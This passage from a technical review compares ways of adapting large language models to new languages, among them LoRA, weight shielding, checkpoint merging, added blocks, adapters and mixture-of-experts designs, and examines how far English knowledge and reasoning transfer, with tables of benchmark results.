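where s is a constant and r, the rank, is much smaller than d and k. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. After training, the developer adds the product to W and the model is the same size as before. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 256, LoRA trains 2.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

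In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full training when adapting Llama 3 8B to Bulgarian on at least 20 billion tokens. English loss rose by 0.017 with LoRA and 0.051 with full training, while the average Bulgarian score rose by 1.2 points with LoRA and 7.6 with full training. LoRA therefore reduced learning proportionally more than it reduced forgetting. They took most settings from a study of program code and did little tuning, so a higher rank might do better. LoRA also barely improved task scores in the Basque experiments of Elhady and colleagues.

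### Shielding the weights that English uses

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) protect single columns of weight matrices in every layer. Their paper, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, addresses a developer who has a finished chat model and only raw text in the target language. The method, SSU, first runs 500 English instruction examples through the model and scores each weight as

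s_ij = |W_ij| × ‖x_j‖,

where ‖x_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the examples. It adds up the scores in each column, freezes the highest-scoring half of the columns and trains the rest on the new language. The embedding and output matrices remain fully trainable.

OLMo 2 chat models were adapted to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, with 200 million tokens for each language. The table shows averages for the 7B model. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that divides the rank among matrices. The translation measure, chrF++, adds short word sequences to chrF.

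| Method | English instructions (IFEval, %) | English arithmetic (GSM8K, %) | Translation into new language (chrF++) | Comprehension in new language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.5 | 79.6 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| Full training | 45.6 | 60.8 | 30.7 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 66.9 | 72.1 | 19.9 | 31.8 |
| Random half of weights frozen | 62.1 | 67.7 | 29.8 | 37.7 |
| SSU | 66.9 | 75.2 | 31.0 | 40.3 |

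SSU preserved nearly all of the instruction following without reducing performance in the target language. The choice of weights was important. Freezing random columns lowered the average English chat score by 18.2%, compared with 5.9% for SSU. Selecting weights by their gradients on the new text lowered it by 27.7%, and 16.9% of the resulting model's English replies mixed in another language, compared with 1.0% for SSU.

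The shape of the frozen blocks also mattered. On Igbo, instruction following was 67.0% with frozen columns, 54.8% with frozen rows and 45.7% with individually chosen weights. Each column of W in y = Wx carries one input into every output, so the trainable columns can still change every output when other columns are frozen. Yamaguchi and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they say that freezing a column leaves one output unchanged. Frozen columns more likely work better because SSU tends to freeze the columns with large inputs. Changing W_ij shifts output i by that change times x_j, so changes to those columns do the most damage.

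Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend freezing less than 40% of the weights when the target language matters most and at least 60% when English does. In tests on Igbo, freezing more than 37.5% sharply lowered accuracy on translated exam questions.

These runs were short and used no English replay, so full training was an unusually weak baseline. After 20 million tokens of Igbo, full training had lowered instruction following by only 3 points. A run of tens of billions of tokens might need more trainable weights than SSU leaves unfrozen, and nobody has shown how much SSU helps when the training mix already contains good English data.

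### Merging checkpoints as training proceeds

Alexandrov and colleagues' main method, Branch-and-Merge, divides the training data into slices. Two copies of the model each train on one slice, and their merged weights become the starting point for the next two copies. Each slice gets one pass, so the total computation is the same as in ordinary training. The simplest merge is

θ′ = (1 − c) θ₁ + c θ₂, usually with c = 0.5.

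They mostly used a spherical version, SLERP, which works on the changes τ = θ(trained) − θ(start), the same kind of weight difference as a chat vector. If φ is the angle between the two changes, the merged change is

τ′ = [sin((1 − c)φ) τ₁ + sin(cφ) τ₂] / sin φ.

A plain average of two weight changes that point in different directions is shorter than either, while SLERP preserves their length. In practice, the two methods gave almost identical results.

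The argument for merging is that each copy's weight change combines a useful part with a random error. Averaging K copies preserves the useful part and shrinks independent errors by a factor of √K. The model also goes through fewer consecutive updates, so its weights move less overall. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after training on about 99 billion tokens, including 17 billion replay tokens.

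| Training | Bulgarian average | English average | Bulgarian loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.2 | 63.9 | 1.695 | 2.042 |
| Ordinary | 53.1 | 64.8 | 1.018 | 2.138 |
| Half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 1.055 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-Merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 1.061 | 2.097 |

English scores rose above the base model's because the replay data included English instruction exercises, so English loss is a better sign of forgetting than those scores. Branch-and-Merge cut the rise in English loss by more than 40%, but halving the learning rate did the same. Both methods moved the weights about 66% as far as ordinary training did. Alexandrov and colleagues say that the lower learning rate severely reduced learning, yet it lowered Bulgarian scores by only half a point, and its model predicted Bulgarian slightly better than the merged one. Most of the protection seems to come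 from moving the weights less, and merging adds about a point on the benchmarks.

The quality of the replay data had a much larger effect than merging. When Mistral 7B trained on Bulgarian with only English web text as replay, its average English score fell from 59.8 to 51.4, or to 54.5 with merging. When the replay data combined web text, encyclopedia articles, code and instruction exercises, the score rose to 62.0 without merging and 63.7 with it.

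### Matching the protection to the task

Freezing a layer prevents both useful and harmful changes during adaptation, and restoring it afterward undoes both. Gemma could already answer most of the comprehension questions, so adaptation had little to add in the middle layers, and restoring them mostly removed damage. But restoring them also removed something they had learned that improved translation scores, even if part of it was only the form of the output.

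Results also vary by language family. Restoring the first nine layers of the joint model improved translation into English by 3.5 points for Slavic languages and 4.4 for Romance languages, but worsened it by 3.3 for Indic languages and 1.7 for Austronesian languages. The base model predicted several of the Austronesian languages poorly, so its early layers may have needed to change more to process them.

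A developer whose adapted model has lost reading comprehension should try restoring the middle layers first, because this takes no training and is easy to undo. For translation, the late layers usually need to keep their adapted weights, and the developer should count empty outputs before trusting a score. SSU has the best evidence for preserving a chat model's ability to follow English instructions during a short run on raw text. For longer runs, varied replay and a moderate learning rate are the first things to try, and merging can add a modest benefit. LoRA protects English well, but in these experiments the model learned too little of the new language for LoRA to be a good default.

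## Adding blocks, adapters and experts

A developer can freeze a model's existing weights and add new ones for the language. The added weights take up memory, and in most designs they also increase the computation needed for each token.

### Block expansion

In *LLaMA Pro*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2024) added whole transformer layers, which they call blocks, to Llama 2 7B. They divided the model's 32 blocks into eight groups of four and inserted a copy of each group's last block directly after the original, for a total of 40 blocks.

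A block adds to its input x instead of replacing it. It does so twice:

x′ = x + Attention(norm(x)), and y = x′ + FeedForward(norm(x′)).

The attention and feed-forward parts end by multiplying by the matrices W_O and W₃, respectively. Wu and colleagues set both matrices to zero in every copy, which makes both added terms zero. Each copy therefore returns its input unchanged (y = x), and the 40-block model initially gives exactly the same output as the 32-block one. They then froze the original blocks and trained only the copies.

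The copied block can learn even though W_O and W₃ start at zero. Its other matrices still produce nonzero values, so W_O and W₃ receive a useful gradient on the first update, and the rest of the block begins to learn once they have changed. An earlier method set the normalization scale to zero instead. Llama's feed-forward part multiplies two transformed versions of its input, so under that method both factors would be zero, the gradient would also be zero, and the block would never learn.

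After training, a new block returns y = x + Δ(x), and the frozen block above it receives this sum instead of the x it was trained on. If all the training text is Arabic, nothing in the loss keeps Δ(x) small on English, so the model's behavior in English can change even though the old weights are frozen. Skipping the new blocks restores the base model exactly, because its weights haven't changed. An application could do this when it knows a request is in English.

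Wu and colleagues tested the method on program code, mathematics and law, not on new languages. After 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics, the model averaged 58.6 on five general English tests, compared with 58.3 for Llama 2. After training on legal text, the average was 56.7 with eight new blocks and 55.0 with ordinary full training, so freezing the original weights reduced the loss of general English ability but didn't prevent it. The eight-block model also scored higher on the legal task, with 75.1 against 70.6. That result depended on spreading the blocks through the network. The score fell to 61.0 with all eight at the top and to 0.8 with all eight at the bottom.

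The eight blocks add about 1.6 billion parameters and a quarter more computation in the layers for every token the model processes. Training only these blocks needs much less memory than full training, because the optimizer stores its extra numbers only for them. But it saves little computation, since the error signal still has to pass back through most of the frozen blocks. By the usual count, training the 40-block model this way takes only about 13% fewer operations per token than training all of Llama 2 7B.

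### The Arabic test

Gosal and colleagues used the same expansion from 32 to 40 blocks to adapt Llama 2 7B to Arabic. They did two training runs, each with 67 billion Arabic tokens. One used only Arabic, and the other added one part English to nine parts Arabic. The Arabic average covers knowledge, common sense, misinformation and bias, while the English average covers common sense.

| Model | Arabic average (%) | English average (%) |
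|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 54.7 |
| Eight new blocks, Arabic only | 42.5 | 55.7 |
| Eight new blocks, 1:9 English to Arabic | 43.2 | 57.8 |

The English data improved both averages, but the English average rose slightly even without it. Gosal and colleagues call block expansion a strong candidate for language adaptation and say it is faster and cheaper to train, but they didn't run full training on the same data mix.

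The paper's nearest comparison is a fully trained Llama 2 7B with an extended vocabulary, which used 20 billion tokens each of Arabic and English. Its ten Arabic scores average 44.2 (the paper reports 43.5, which doesn't match the individual scores), up from 38.5. This is a gain of 5.7 points, compared with 4.8 for block expansion.

The two methods may have trained on almost the same amount of Arabic text, despite their different token counts. In a separate test of tokenizers, one Arabic corpus came to 67.3 billion tokens with Llama 2's original tokenizer and 19.4 billion with the extended one. The amounts of text would be similar if the block-expansion runs used the original tokenizer, which would also explain the matching figure.

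The comparison doesn't show that block expansion protects English better either. On the six common-sense tests with scores for both Llama 2 and the fully trained model, the average rose from 55.9 to 57.8 after full training. The reported English averages, 54.1 before and 52.3 after, aren't directly comparable because the second leaves out PIQA, on which Llama 2 scored 77.0. Full training with plenty of English text apparently did no more harm than adding blocks.

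### Widening the whole network

Block expansion makes a network deeper. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Grow Up and Merge*, made it wider and then trained all the weights. (The current version of the paper is called *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*.) Their technique, HyperCloning, repeats every hidden state to double its length and builds each larger weight matrix from scaled copies of the old one:

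½ [W W; W W] · [x; x] = [Wx; Wx].

This upscaling also leaves the output unchanged at first. It enlarged an English model from 180 million parameters to 572 million. Glocker and colleagues compared three ways to adapt the model to a new language: adapting the small model as it was, widening it just before adaptation, or widening it earlier and training the larger model on more English first. All three used the same total amount of English and target-language text.

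They scored each adapted model by dividing their larger English model's loss on English sentences by the adapted model's loss on translations of those sentences into the new language. Higher is better, and 1 means equal loss. In all 12 languages of the current version, widening the model before the extra English training beat leaving it small, by 0.006 (Zulu) to 0.162 (Swedish). Widening just before adaptation was less reliable and did worse than the small model in Faroese and Zulu. Faroese had only 230 million tokens of text, which was probably too little to train the additional weights.

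The larger models also kept more English. In the 2025 version, which covers five languages, the same ratio computed on English text was 0.81 for the small adapted models and 0.83 to 0.86 for the larger ones. The larger English model would score 1, so even its adapted versions had lost a good deal of English.

These comparisons use equal amounts of text, but the larger model needs about three times as much computation per token. When Glocker and colleagues matched total computation, including the English training, the small models scored 3.9 to 9.2 points higher in the new language than models widened before the English stage. Models widened just before adaptation came within 0.7 points of the small ones in Swedish, Estonian and Persian but did worse where text was scarcest. Models widened before the English stage still lost 0.5 to 2.9 fewer points in English than the small models at equal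 computation.

Upscaling therefore gets more from scarce text but uses more compute. A developer can get much the same benefit by downloading a larger base model that someone else has already trained on English. The result may change with model size, since both models were far smaller than the ones developers usually adapt.

Glocker and colleagues also merged models that they had adapted to different languages. Merging worked better with larger models than with small ones, but every merged model was worse than its components at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The merge of Icelandic and Faroese, the most closely related pair, kept the most ability, and the merge of Estonian and Persian kept the least. Simple averaging worked best. Models merged with a method that first randomly drops part of each weight change scored at chance level.

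### Language adapters

A language adapter is a much smaller addition. Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues established the design in 2020 with MAD-X, a method for multilingual encoders. It inserts a small module into each layer of a frozen model, which changes the hidden state h to

h + U f(D h).

D compresses h to a shorter vector, f sets negative values to zero, and U expands the result to the original length. Training on raw text in the new language updates only D and U. In Llama 2 7B, adapters that compress 4,096 numbers to 256 in each of the 32 layers would add about 67 million parameters, or 1% of the model's total.

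MAD-X uses separate adapters for the language and the task. It trains the task adapter on a task such as labeling names, using English examples and an English language adapter. Replacing the English language adapter with, say, a Swahili one then lets the model do the task in Swahili. Removing the adapters restores the original model, just as skipping new blocks does. Unlike a LoRA update, an adapter can't be folded into the old weights, because f is nonlinear, so the model has to run the adapter at every layer.

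The small size of these modules may limit what the model can learn. Glocker and colleagues cite earlier work on BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. In that work, full training worked better at 560 million parameters, but adapters and similar methods often worked better in larger models. In the Bulgarian experiment, however, an 8-billion-parameter model learned much less with LoRA than with full training. The amount of text could explain the difference, because a small module may be enough for a short run but too small for billions of tokens.

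### Experts and a router

A mixture-of-experts model can gain many parameters without using all of them on every token, because a small router sends each token to only a few of the feed-forward parts, called experts, in each layer. In *MoE-LPR*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this design to add Greek, Hungarian and Turkish to Qwen1.5-1.8B while trying to preserve its English, Chinese and Spanish.

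They gave every layer five copies of its original feed-forward part. The router scores all six experts and uses the two with the highest scores:

G(x) = softmax(x W_r), and y = x + Σ [Gᵢ(x) / (sum of the two scores)] Eᵢ(x).

At the start all the experts E are identical and the two weights add up to one, so the output is the same as before whichever experts the router picks. Zhou and colleagues then trained the new experts and the router on 8 billion tokens per new language, with everything else frozen. They added a loss term so that the router would use all the experts. Starting the new experts from random values instead of copies lowered the final average in the new languages from 45.1 to 38.4.

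The model learned the three languages better with its attention weights frozen than with full training. Changing these weights evidently isn't necessary for language adaptation, at least for languages that the tokenizer already handles well, although Tran and colleagues concluded that attention "routes" this adaptation.

At this point, the model's average in the old languages had dropped from 54.0 to 47.1, although all its old weights were intact. The router had never learned where to send English text. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained only the router in a second stage, on a mix of new and old languages that included 138 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. The loss was

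L = L(next token) − 0.1 × Σ ln G₀(x), with the sum over tokens in the old languages,

where G₀ is the router's score for the original expert. The second term gets smaller as the router sends more old-language text there. This stage raised the old-language average to 52.1 and left the new languages unchanged. Without the second term, the average reached 51.3, so most of the recovery came simply from training the router on the old languages.

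Training the router also helped in languages that weren't in its training data. In French and Portuguese, the base model averaged 46.4, the expanded model 45.3 and a fully trained model 42.5.

Zhou and colleagues want old-language tokens to go through the original expert so that the model works exactly as it did before. Their design can't quite achieve this, because the router always sends each token to two experts. If it gives the original expert a score of 0.8 and the second expert 0.1, the second expert still contributes a ninth of the output.

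### Fewer experts where languages are similar

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less, but Better*, address this problem by placing a classifier in front of the router. When the classifier labels a token as belonging to an old language, it sends the token only to the original expert. They added classifiers to the seven layers, out of 24, where old and new languages had the most similar hidden states, because the router is most likely to confuse the languages there.

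Their method, LayerMoE, also varies the number of experts. If Sᵢ is the average similarity between languages in layer i, the layer gets

Nᵢ = δ × (1/Sᵢ) / Σ (1/Sⱼ)

experts, rounded up, where δ is the intended total. A layer with a similarity of 0.2 gets about twice as many as one with 0.4. The idea is that layers where languages look alike do work that all languages share and need few additional parameters.

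Each part had a small effect. Allocating the experts at random lowered the average for Greek, Hungarian and Turkish by 0.6 points, and removing the classifiers lowered the old-language average by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of classifiers based on their benchmark results, which may slightly exaggerate the benefit.

LayerMoE's results are more impressive when it is trained on one group of languages after another. The model averaged 34.7 in Greek, Hungarian and Turkish after training on them, and 34.6 after further training on Bengali, Hindi and Nepali. In the reverse order, the average for Bengali, Hindi and Nepali fell from 29.9 to 29.8. Scores in the old languages stayed within half a point of the base model's in both cases. However, each group added 1.6 billion parameters, so the model almost tripled in size.

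### Memory, speed and retained ability

The most direct comparison of these methods uses Qwen1.5-1.8B with Greek, Hungarian and Turkish. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The results with 8 billion tokens per new language come from Zhou and colleagues, and those with 2 billion come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Tokens per new language | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | New languages (%) | Old languages (%) |
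|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 1.8B | 1.8B | 28.9 | 46.5 |
| Full training | 8B | 1.8B | 1.8B | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8B | 1.8B | 1.8B | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| 12 new blocks | 8B | 2.4B | 2.4B | 30.9 | 43.2 |
| Eight LoRA modules with a router | 8B | 2.6B | 2.6B | 32.7 | 43.6 |
| MoE-LPR, five new experts per layer | 8B | 5.8B | 2.6B | 35.9 | 44.6 |
| MoE-LPR, five new experts per layer | 2B | 5.8B | 2.6B | 34.5 | 45.4 |
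| MoE-LPR, two new experts per layer | 2B | 3.4B | 2.6B | 33.8 | 45.3 |
| LayerMoE | 2B | 3.4B | at most 2.6B | 34.7 | 45.8 |

Adding new blocks preserved the old languages slightly better than full training but produced smaller gains on these questions. On translation, adding blocks did better, scoring 81.8 compared with 77.5 for full training and 55.4 for the base model. Adding 24 blocks instead of 12 worsened results in both the new and the old languages.

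The experts gave the largest gain in the new languages, but they also added the most parameters. The extra parameters don't fully explain the gain, because Zhou and colleagues report that even one new expert per layer beat both the added blocks and the LoRA modules. They say the design keeps inference compute the same, but this is true only between versions with different numbers of experts. Compared with the base model, using two experts instead of one raises the parameters used per token by about 44%. At 16 bits per parameter, storage grows from 3.6 to 11.6 gigabytes.

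LayerMoE matched the larger MoE-LPR model with 60% fewer new parameters. But giving each layer two new experts instead of five removed as many parameters and lowered scores by only 0.7 points in the new languages and 0.1 in the old ones. So a developer could get most of the benefit without measuring any similarities. On Llama 3.2 3B, LayerMoE's lead over MoE-LPR shrank to 0.2 points in both groups of languages, and neither method caused a measurable loss in the old ones.

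New parameters probably protect old languages less than the table suggests. Old-language text made up less than 1% of the training data in the full-training run, far below the 10% to 30% that works well elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which full training with more than 25% replay recovered over 95.7% of the original performance. MoE-LPR kept 96.6% by their count, which includes translation. Its main advantage may therefore be that it needs so little replay. The LoRA result also looks unusually bad, since LoRA caused less forgetting than full training in the Bulgarian experiment.

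For a single new language, full training with enough English replay gives a model that takes fewer resources to run, and no experiment here shows that adding parameters works better. Experts are more attractive when a developer plans to add languages in several rounds and has memory to spare. New blocks or adapters suit an application that can identify English requests and bypass the additions for them, which fully restores the base model's English.

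## What English knowledge and reasoning the adapted model can use

Preserving a model's English is more useful if the model can also apply what it learned in English when it works in the target language. This transfer is not guaranteed. For example, a model that can answer correctly in English when asked where Albert Einstein died may still get the answer wrong in Persian.

How well the adapted model can use what it learned in English depends on the type of knowledge or skill. Facts known worldwide, such as where Einstein died, appear many times in English text, so the model has probably learned them and only needs to retrieve them in the new language. Facts about the target culture, such as the birthplace of a minor Persian poet, are rare in English text, so the model may not have learned them. Reasoning depends less on having seen any particular text, but the model still has to understand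 the question and write out the steps in some language.

### Asking for the same fact in two languages

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answers to the same questions in different languages. Researchers test it with paired questions, which ask for one fact in each language. Separate accuracy scores aren't enough, because a model with 50% accuracy in both languages could know the same half of the facts in both or a different half in each. Paired questions make it possible to calculate

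transfer rate = (facts correct in both languages) / (facts correct in English).

A model can also be consistently wrong. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) therefore introduced RankC, which compares how a model ranks the candidate answers in each language, whether or not the top one is right. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, compute it as a rank correlation. For one question with five candidates, this is

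ρ = 1 − Σ d² / 20,

where d is the difference between a candidate's ranks in the two languages. If the top answer is the same but the other four come in reverse order, ρ is 0. If the top two candidates trade places, ρ is 0.9 even though the model now gives a different answer. The transfer rate is therefore closer to what a user would notice.

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* found that larger models recalled more facts correctly in most languages, but their answers weren't more consistent across languages. The paper also describes editing a model to add a small sample of new facts in English. These facts carried over only to languages whose answers were already highly consistent with English, as measured by RankC.

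A model can contain a fact and still answer inconsistently across languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) gives the example of Llama 2 failing to name the capital of Canada when asked in Chinese. The paper attributes the error to the last step, in which the model has to turn an answer from its shared middle layers into Chinese.

### Removing facts from the Persian text

We can't tell whether an ordinary adapted model learned a fact from English, because the target-language text may contain it too. To rule this out, Oji and colleagues deleted chosen facts from the Persian text before training. They started from Glocker and colleagues' widened English model, which has 572 million parameters, and continued pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text plus about 8 billion tokens of replay. They then repeated the run with several edited versions of the Persian corpus.

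The test covers 500 facts, 386 with globally prominent subjects and 114 with subjects from Persian culture. For each fact, the model scores five sentences that differ only in the answer, and the most probable one counts as its choice. The wrong answers are deliberately plausible, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Random guessing gives 20%, but the English model scored 26.0% before any Persian training.

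| Training text | Persian accuracy, all facts (%) | Facts correct in English (%) | Facts wrong in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Persian only | 35.0 | 39.0 | 33.0 |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Same, without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Same, without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
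| Same, with neutral sentences in place of those | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Same, without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Deleting only the sentences that contain both subject and answer left too many of the facts in the corpus, probably because a document can mention the two in neighboring sentences. Deleting every sentence that names the subject removed 8.5% of the Persian tokens and lowered accuracy. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text didn't lower accuracy, so the drop came from the missing facts, not the smaller corpus.

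Under the strictest removal, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the facts in Persian that it had answered correctly in English. Some of these were lucky guesses. If we take its 24.4% accuracy on the other facts as the rate of lucky guesses, knowledge from English explains the answer for about a fifth of the facts:

(39.9 − 24.4) / (100 − 24.4) ≈ 0.21.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the model must also have guessed some of its correct English answers.

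This test is harder than ordinary adaptation because the model had never encountered the person's name in Persian script. It had to recognize an unfamiliar spelling before it could use anything it had learned about the person. Oji and colleagues tried to correct for this by inserting neutral sentences containing the name, but accuracy fell further. They suggest that the repetitive sentences may have weakened the model's existing associations with the name.

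English seems to help more when the Persian text also mentions the subject. With the full Persian corpus, the model that started from English scored 11.6 points higher than the one trained on Persian alone. With every mention of the subject deleted from the corpus, it scored only 6.4 points higher than the English model with no Persian training. This could be because Persian mentions connect a name to facts the model already knows, or because English pretraining makes the model better at learning facts from Persian, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

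Facts transferred much more often when the English corpus mentioned their subjects frequently. Those about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions transferred at about the rate of guessing, compared with 46% to 51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions. The median was 196,000 mentions for the globally prominent subjects and 284 for the Persian ones.

Oji and colleagues report that 25.0% of Persian-related facts transferred, compared with 41.5% of general ones. But the model answered only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts correctly in English, or about 24 facts, so the 25.0% is about six of those. It is safer to conclude that the model had learned almost nothing about Persian culture from English and so had little to transfer.

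Easier tests make transfer look better. When the wrong answers were drawn at random, the overall transfer rate rose from 39.9% to 49.9%, and Persian-related facts transferred at a higher rate than general ones, because the model can often use a Persian name to pick out the only Iranian city on the list. Transfer could also be stronger in a large model or between two languages written in Latin letters, since this model is small and Persian and English use different scripts.

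### Learning new facts in one language

A larger model that already handled both languages well had a similar problem with new facts. In *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Japanese-English model on biomedical research abstracts in one language at a time. Each run made four passes over half a billion tokens. They generated the test questions from the same documents, so the training text contained the answers.

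Training in English raised accuracy on reworded English questions from 32.6% to 54.7%, but it raised accuracy on Japanese questions about the same material by only 3.6 points. Training in Japanese raised Japanese accuracy from 34.9% to 53.8% and English accuracy by 3.1 points. The model's loss on Japanese documents fell at the start of English training, but mainly on numbers, punctuation and English words inside the Japanese text. The loss soon began to rise again, and forgetting offset part of the gain.

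This result comes from training on a specialist subject, and adaptation to a new language could work differently. Still, it suggests that replaying English text during continued pretraining teaches the model few new facts that it can use in the target language.

### Scores that follow total training and scores that follow Japanese training

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, by Takase and Honda, examines which parts of a model's training improve its performance in Japanese. They tested four models adapted to Japanese, their base models, and two model families trained from scratch on a large amount of Japanese text. Two of the five tests, MGSM mathematics and MMLU-ProX exam questions, are translations from English. The other three test knowledge of Japanese culture through NIILC's encyclopedia questions, exam questions on Japanese subjects, and a quiz.

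Most developers don't publish how much Japanese their models trained on, so Takase and Honda estimated it. They had each base model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and counted how many were in each language. Meta has published the language shares for Llama 2, and the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the actual one (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). They measured training compute as the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

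The table shows results for the Japanese tests, and its last column averages the three culture tests. Japanese compute is calculated from token estimates. Bakeneko started from the Qwen2.5 base model, while ELYZA and ABEJA started from its instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Japanese compute (10²¹) | Mathematics | Exam questions | NIILC | Culture average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.2 | 53.2 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 43.3 |
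| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 3.9 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.6 | 82.4 | 51.0 | 35.4 | 56.0 |
| Bakeneko 32B | 5.2 | 84.0 | 64.9 | 32.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 4.6 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 26.8 | 53.7 |
| ELYZA 32B | 5.2 | 69.2 | 62.9 | 36.2 | 61.7 |
| ABEJA 32B | 6.8 | 32.8 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 68.0 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B (from scratch) | 7.0 | 60.4 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 67.4 |
| LLM-jp 3.1 13B (from scratch) | 11.8 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 51.2 | 67.1 |

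Takase and Honda found that scores on the translated tests rose with the logarithm of total training compute, whatever the language of the text, while scores on the culture tests rose with the logarithm of the compute used to train on Japanese text. Qwen2.5 32B, which had far more total compute than the 8B Swallow, scored 22 points higher in mathematics. On the culture tests, the instruction-tuned Qwen averaged 53.7, ELYZA 61.7 and ABEJA 68.0, which matches their ranking by Japanese compute. But the pattern doesn't hold for every pair of models. Qwen2.5 32B had slightly more Japanese compute than Swallow but scored 23 points lower on NIILC.

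The gain on culture questions probably comes from new knowledge. When Fujii and colleagues compared the original Swallow with Llama 2 question by question on NIILC, many answers changed from wrong to right and few from right to wrong.

Total compute doesn't fully explain the results on the translated tests, though. The newer Swallow trained on 210 billion Japanese tokens, which by these estimates is only about 1.4% of the number used in Llama 3.1's entire pretraining. Yet its Japanese score on the exam questions rose by 7.5 points while its English score barely changed (43.5 to 43.0), which cut the gap between the languages from 14.8 points to 6.8. Adaptation most likely made more of what Llama had learned in English available in Japanese. The instruction tuning that followed may also have contributed to the gain.

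### Whether adaptation saves compute

Takase and Honda conclude that continued pretraining saves no compute over training from scratch. When they plot culture scores against total compute, the adapted models' scores rise almost vertically, which makes adaptation appear to need very little compute. When they count only Japanese compute, the adapted models fall near the same line as the others.

The data are too scattered to support such a firm conclusion. The models come from different developers and differ in training text, size and instruction tuning, and only four of them are adaptations. The two fitted lines explain 60% of the variation in the translated tests and 57% in the culture tests. Some models also depart from the pattern. Swallow has the highest culture average in the table, though it used about half as much Japanese compute as Sarashina and a third as much as LLM-jp. Bakeneko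 was trained on 18 billion more Japanese tokens than its base model but scored no higher on these tests.

The comparison also includes, in the adapted models' compute, the Japanese training that Llama 3.1 had already received. Swallow's developers downloaded Llama 3.1, so their own Japanese compute was 1.7 × 10²¹, a quarter of Sarashina's. They also didn't have to repeat Llama's English training, whereas an estimated 74% of the text that Sarashina's developers had to train on was English. For a developer today, adapting an existing model clearly takes less compute than training one from scratch.

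Their result is more convincing as a claim about knowledge. A model that has learned a lot from English still seems to need Japanese text to learn about Japan, and the Persian model similarly knew little about Persian culture. This is compatible with the 25% to 50% savings that Zheng and colleagues found when adapting models to Chinese, because they measured loss on ordinary text, which depends far more on grammar and common words than on cultural facts.

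### Reasoning in English or in the target language

Arithmetic carries over better than facts. Fujii and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B scored 52.8% on English arithmetic problems and 35.6% on Japanese ones before adaptation, and 48.7% and 48.4% afterward. The gap also closed in the smaller models.

Fujii and colleagues infer that English reasoning hadn't fully transferred, because the Japanese scores stayed below Llama 2's original English scores. But the adapted models did about equally well in both languages, so the shortfall looks more like forgetting than failed transfer. The comparison between languages is approximate, since the English test had more problems and more solved examples in the prompt.

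A model can also read a problem in one language and solve it in another. Takase and Honda tested this on MGSM by pairing the questions in the six solved examples with solutions in English, Chinese or Japanese. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | English question, English solution | Japanese question, English solution | Japanese question, Japanese solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.0 | 58.8 | 53.2 |
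| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 76.8 | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 87.2 | 71.2 | 76.0 |
| Bakeneko 32B | 94.4 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| ELYZA 32B | 61.6 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| ABEJA 32B | 90.8 | 83.2 | 32.8 |
| LLM-jp 3.1 13B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 66.0 |

These results let us separate understanding the question from writing the solution. Llama 3.1 lost 21.2 points when the question changed from English to Japanese, and another 5.6 when the solution did too. Swallow lost 10.4 and 6.4 points. Adaptation therefore seems to have helped mainly with understanding Japanese questions, while reasoning in Japanese remained slightly worse than reasoning in English. With only 250 problems, differences of a few points are uncertain.

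All four adapted models solved more Japanese problems when reasoning in English than in Japanese, though Bakeneko solved only four more. LLM-jp, whose pretraining text was about 36% Japanese, did slightly better in Japanese. Takase and Honda conclude that models reason best in a language that was common in their pretraining. If so, continued pretraining on a few tens or hundreds of billions of tokens isn't enough to make the target language the better one for reasoning.

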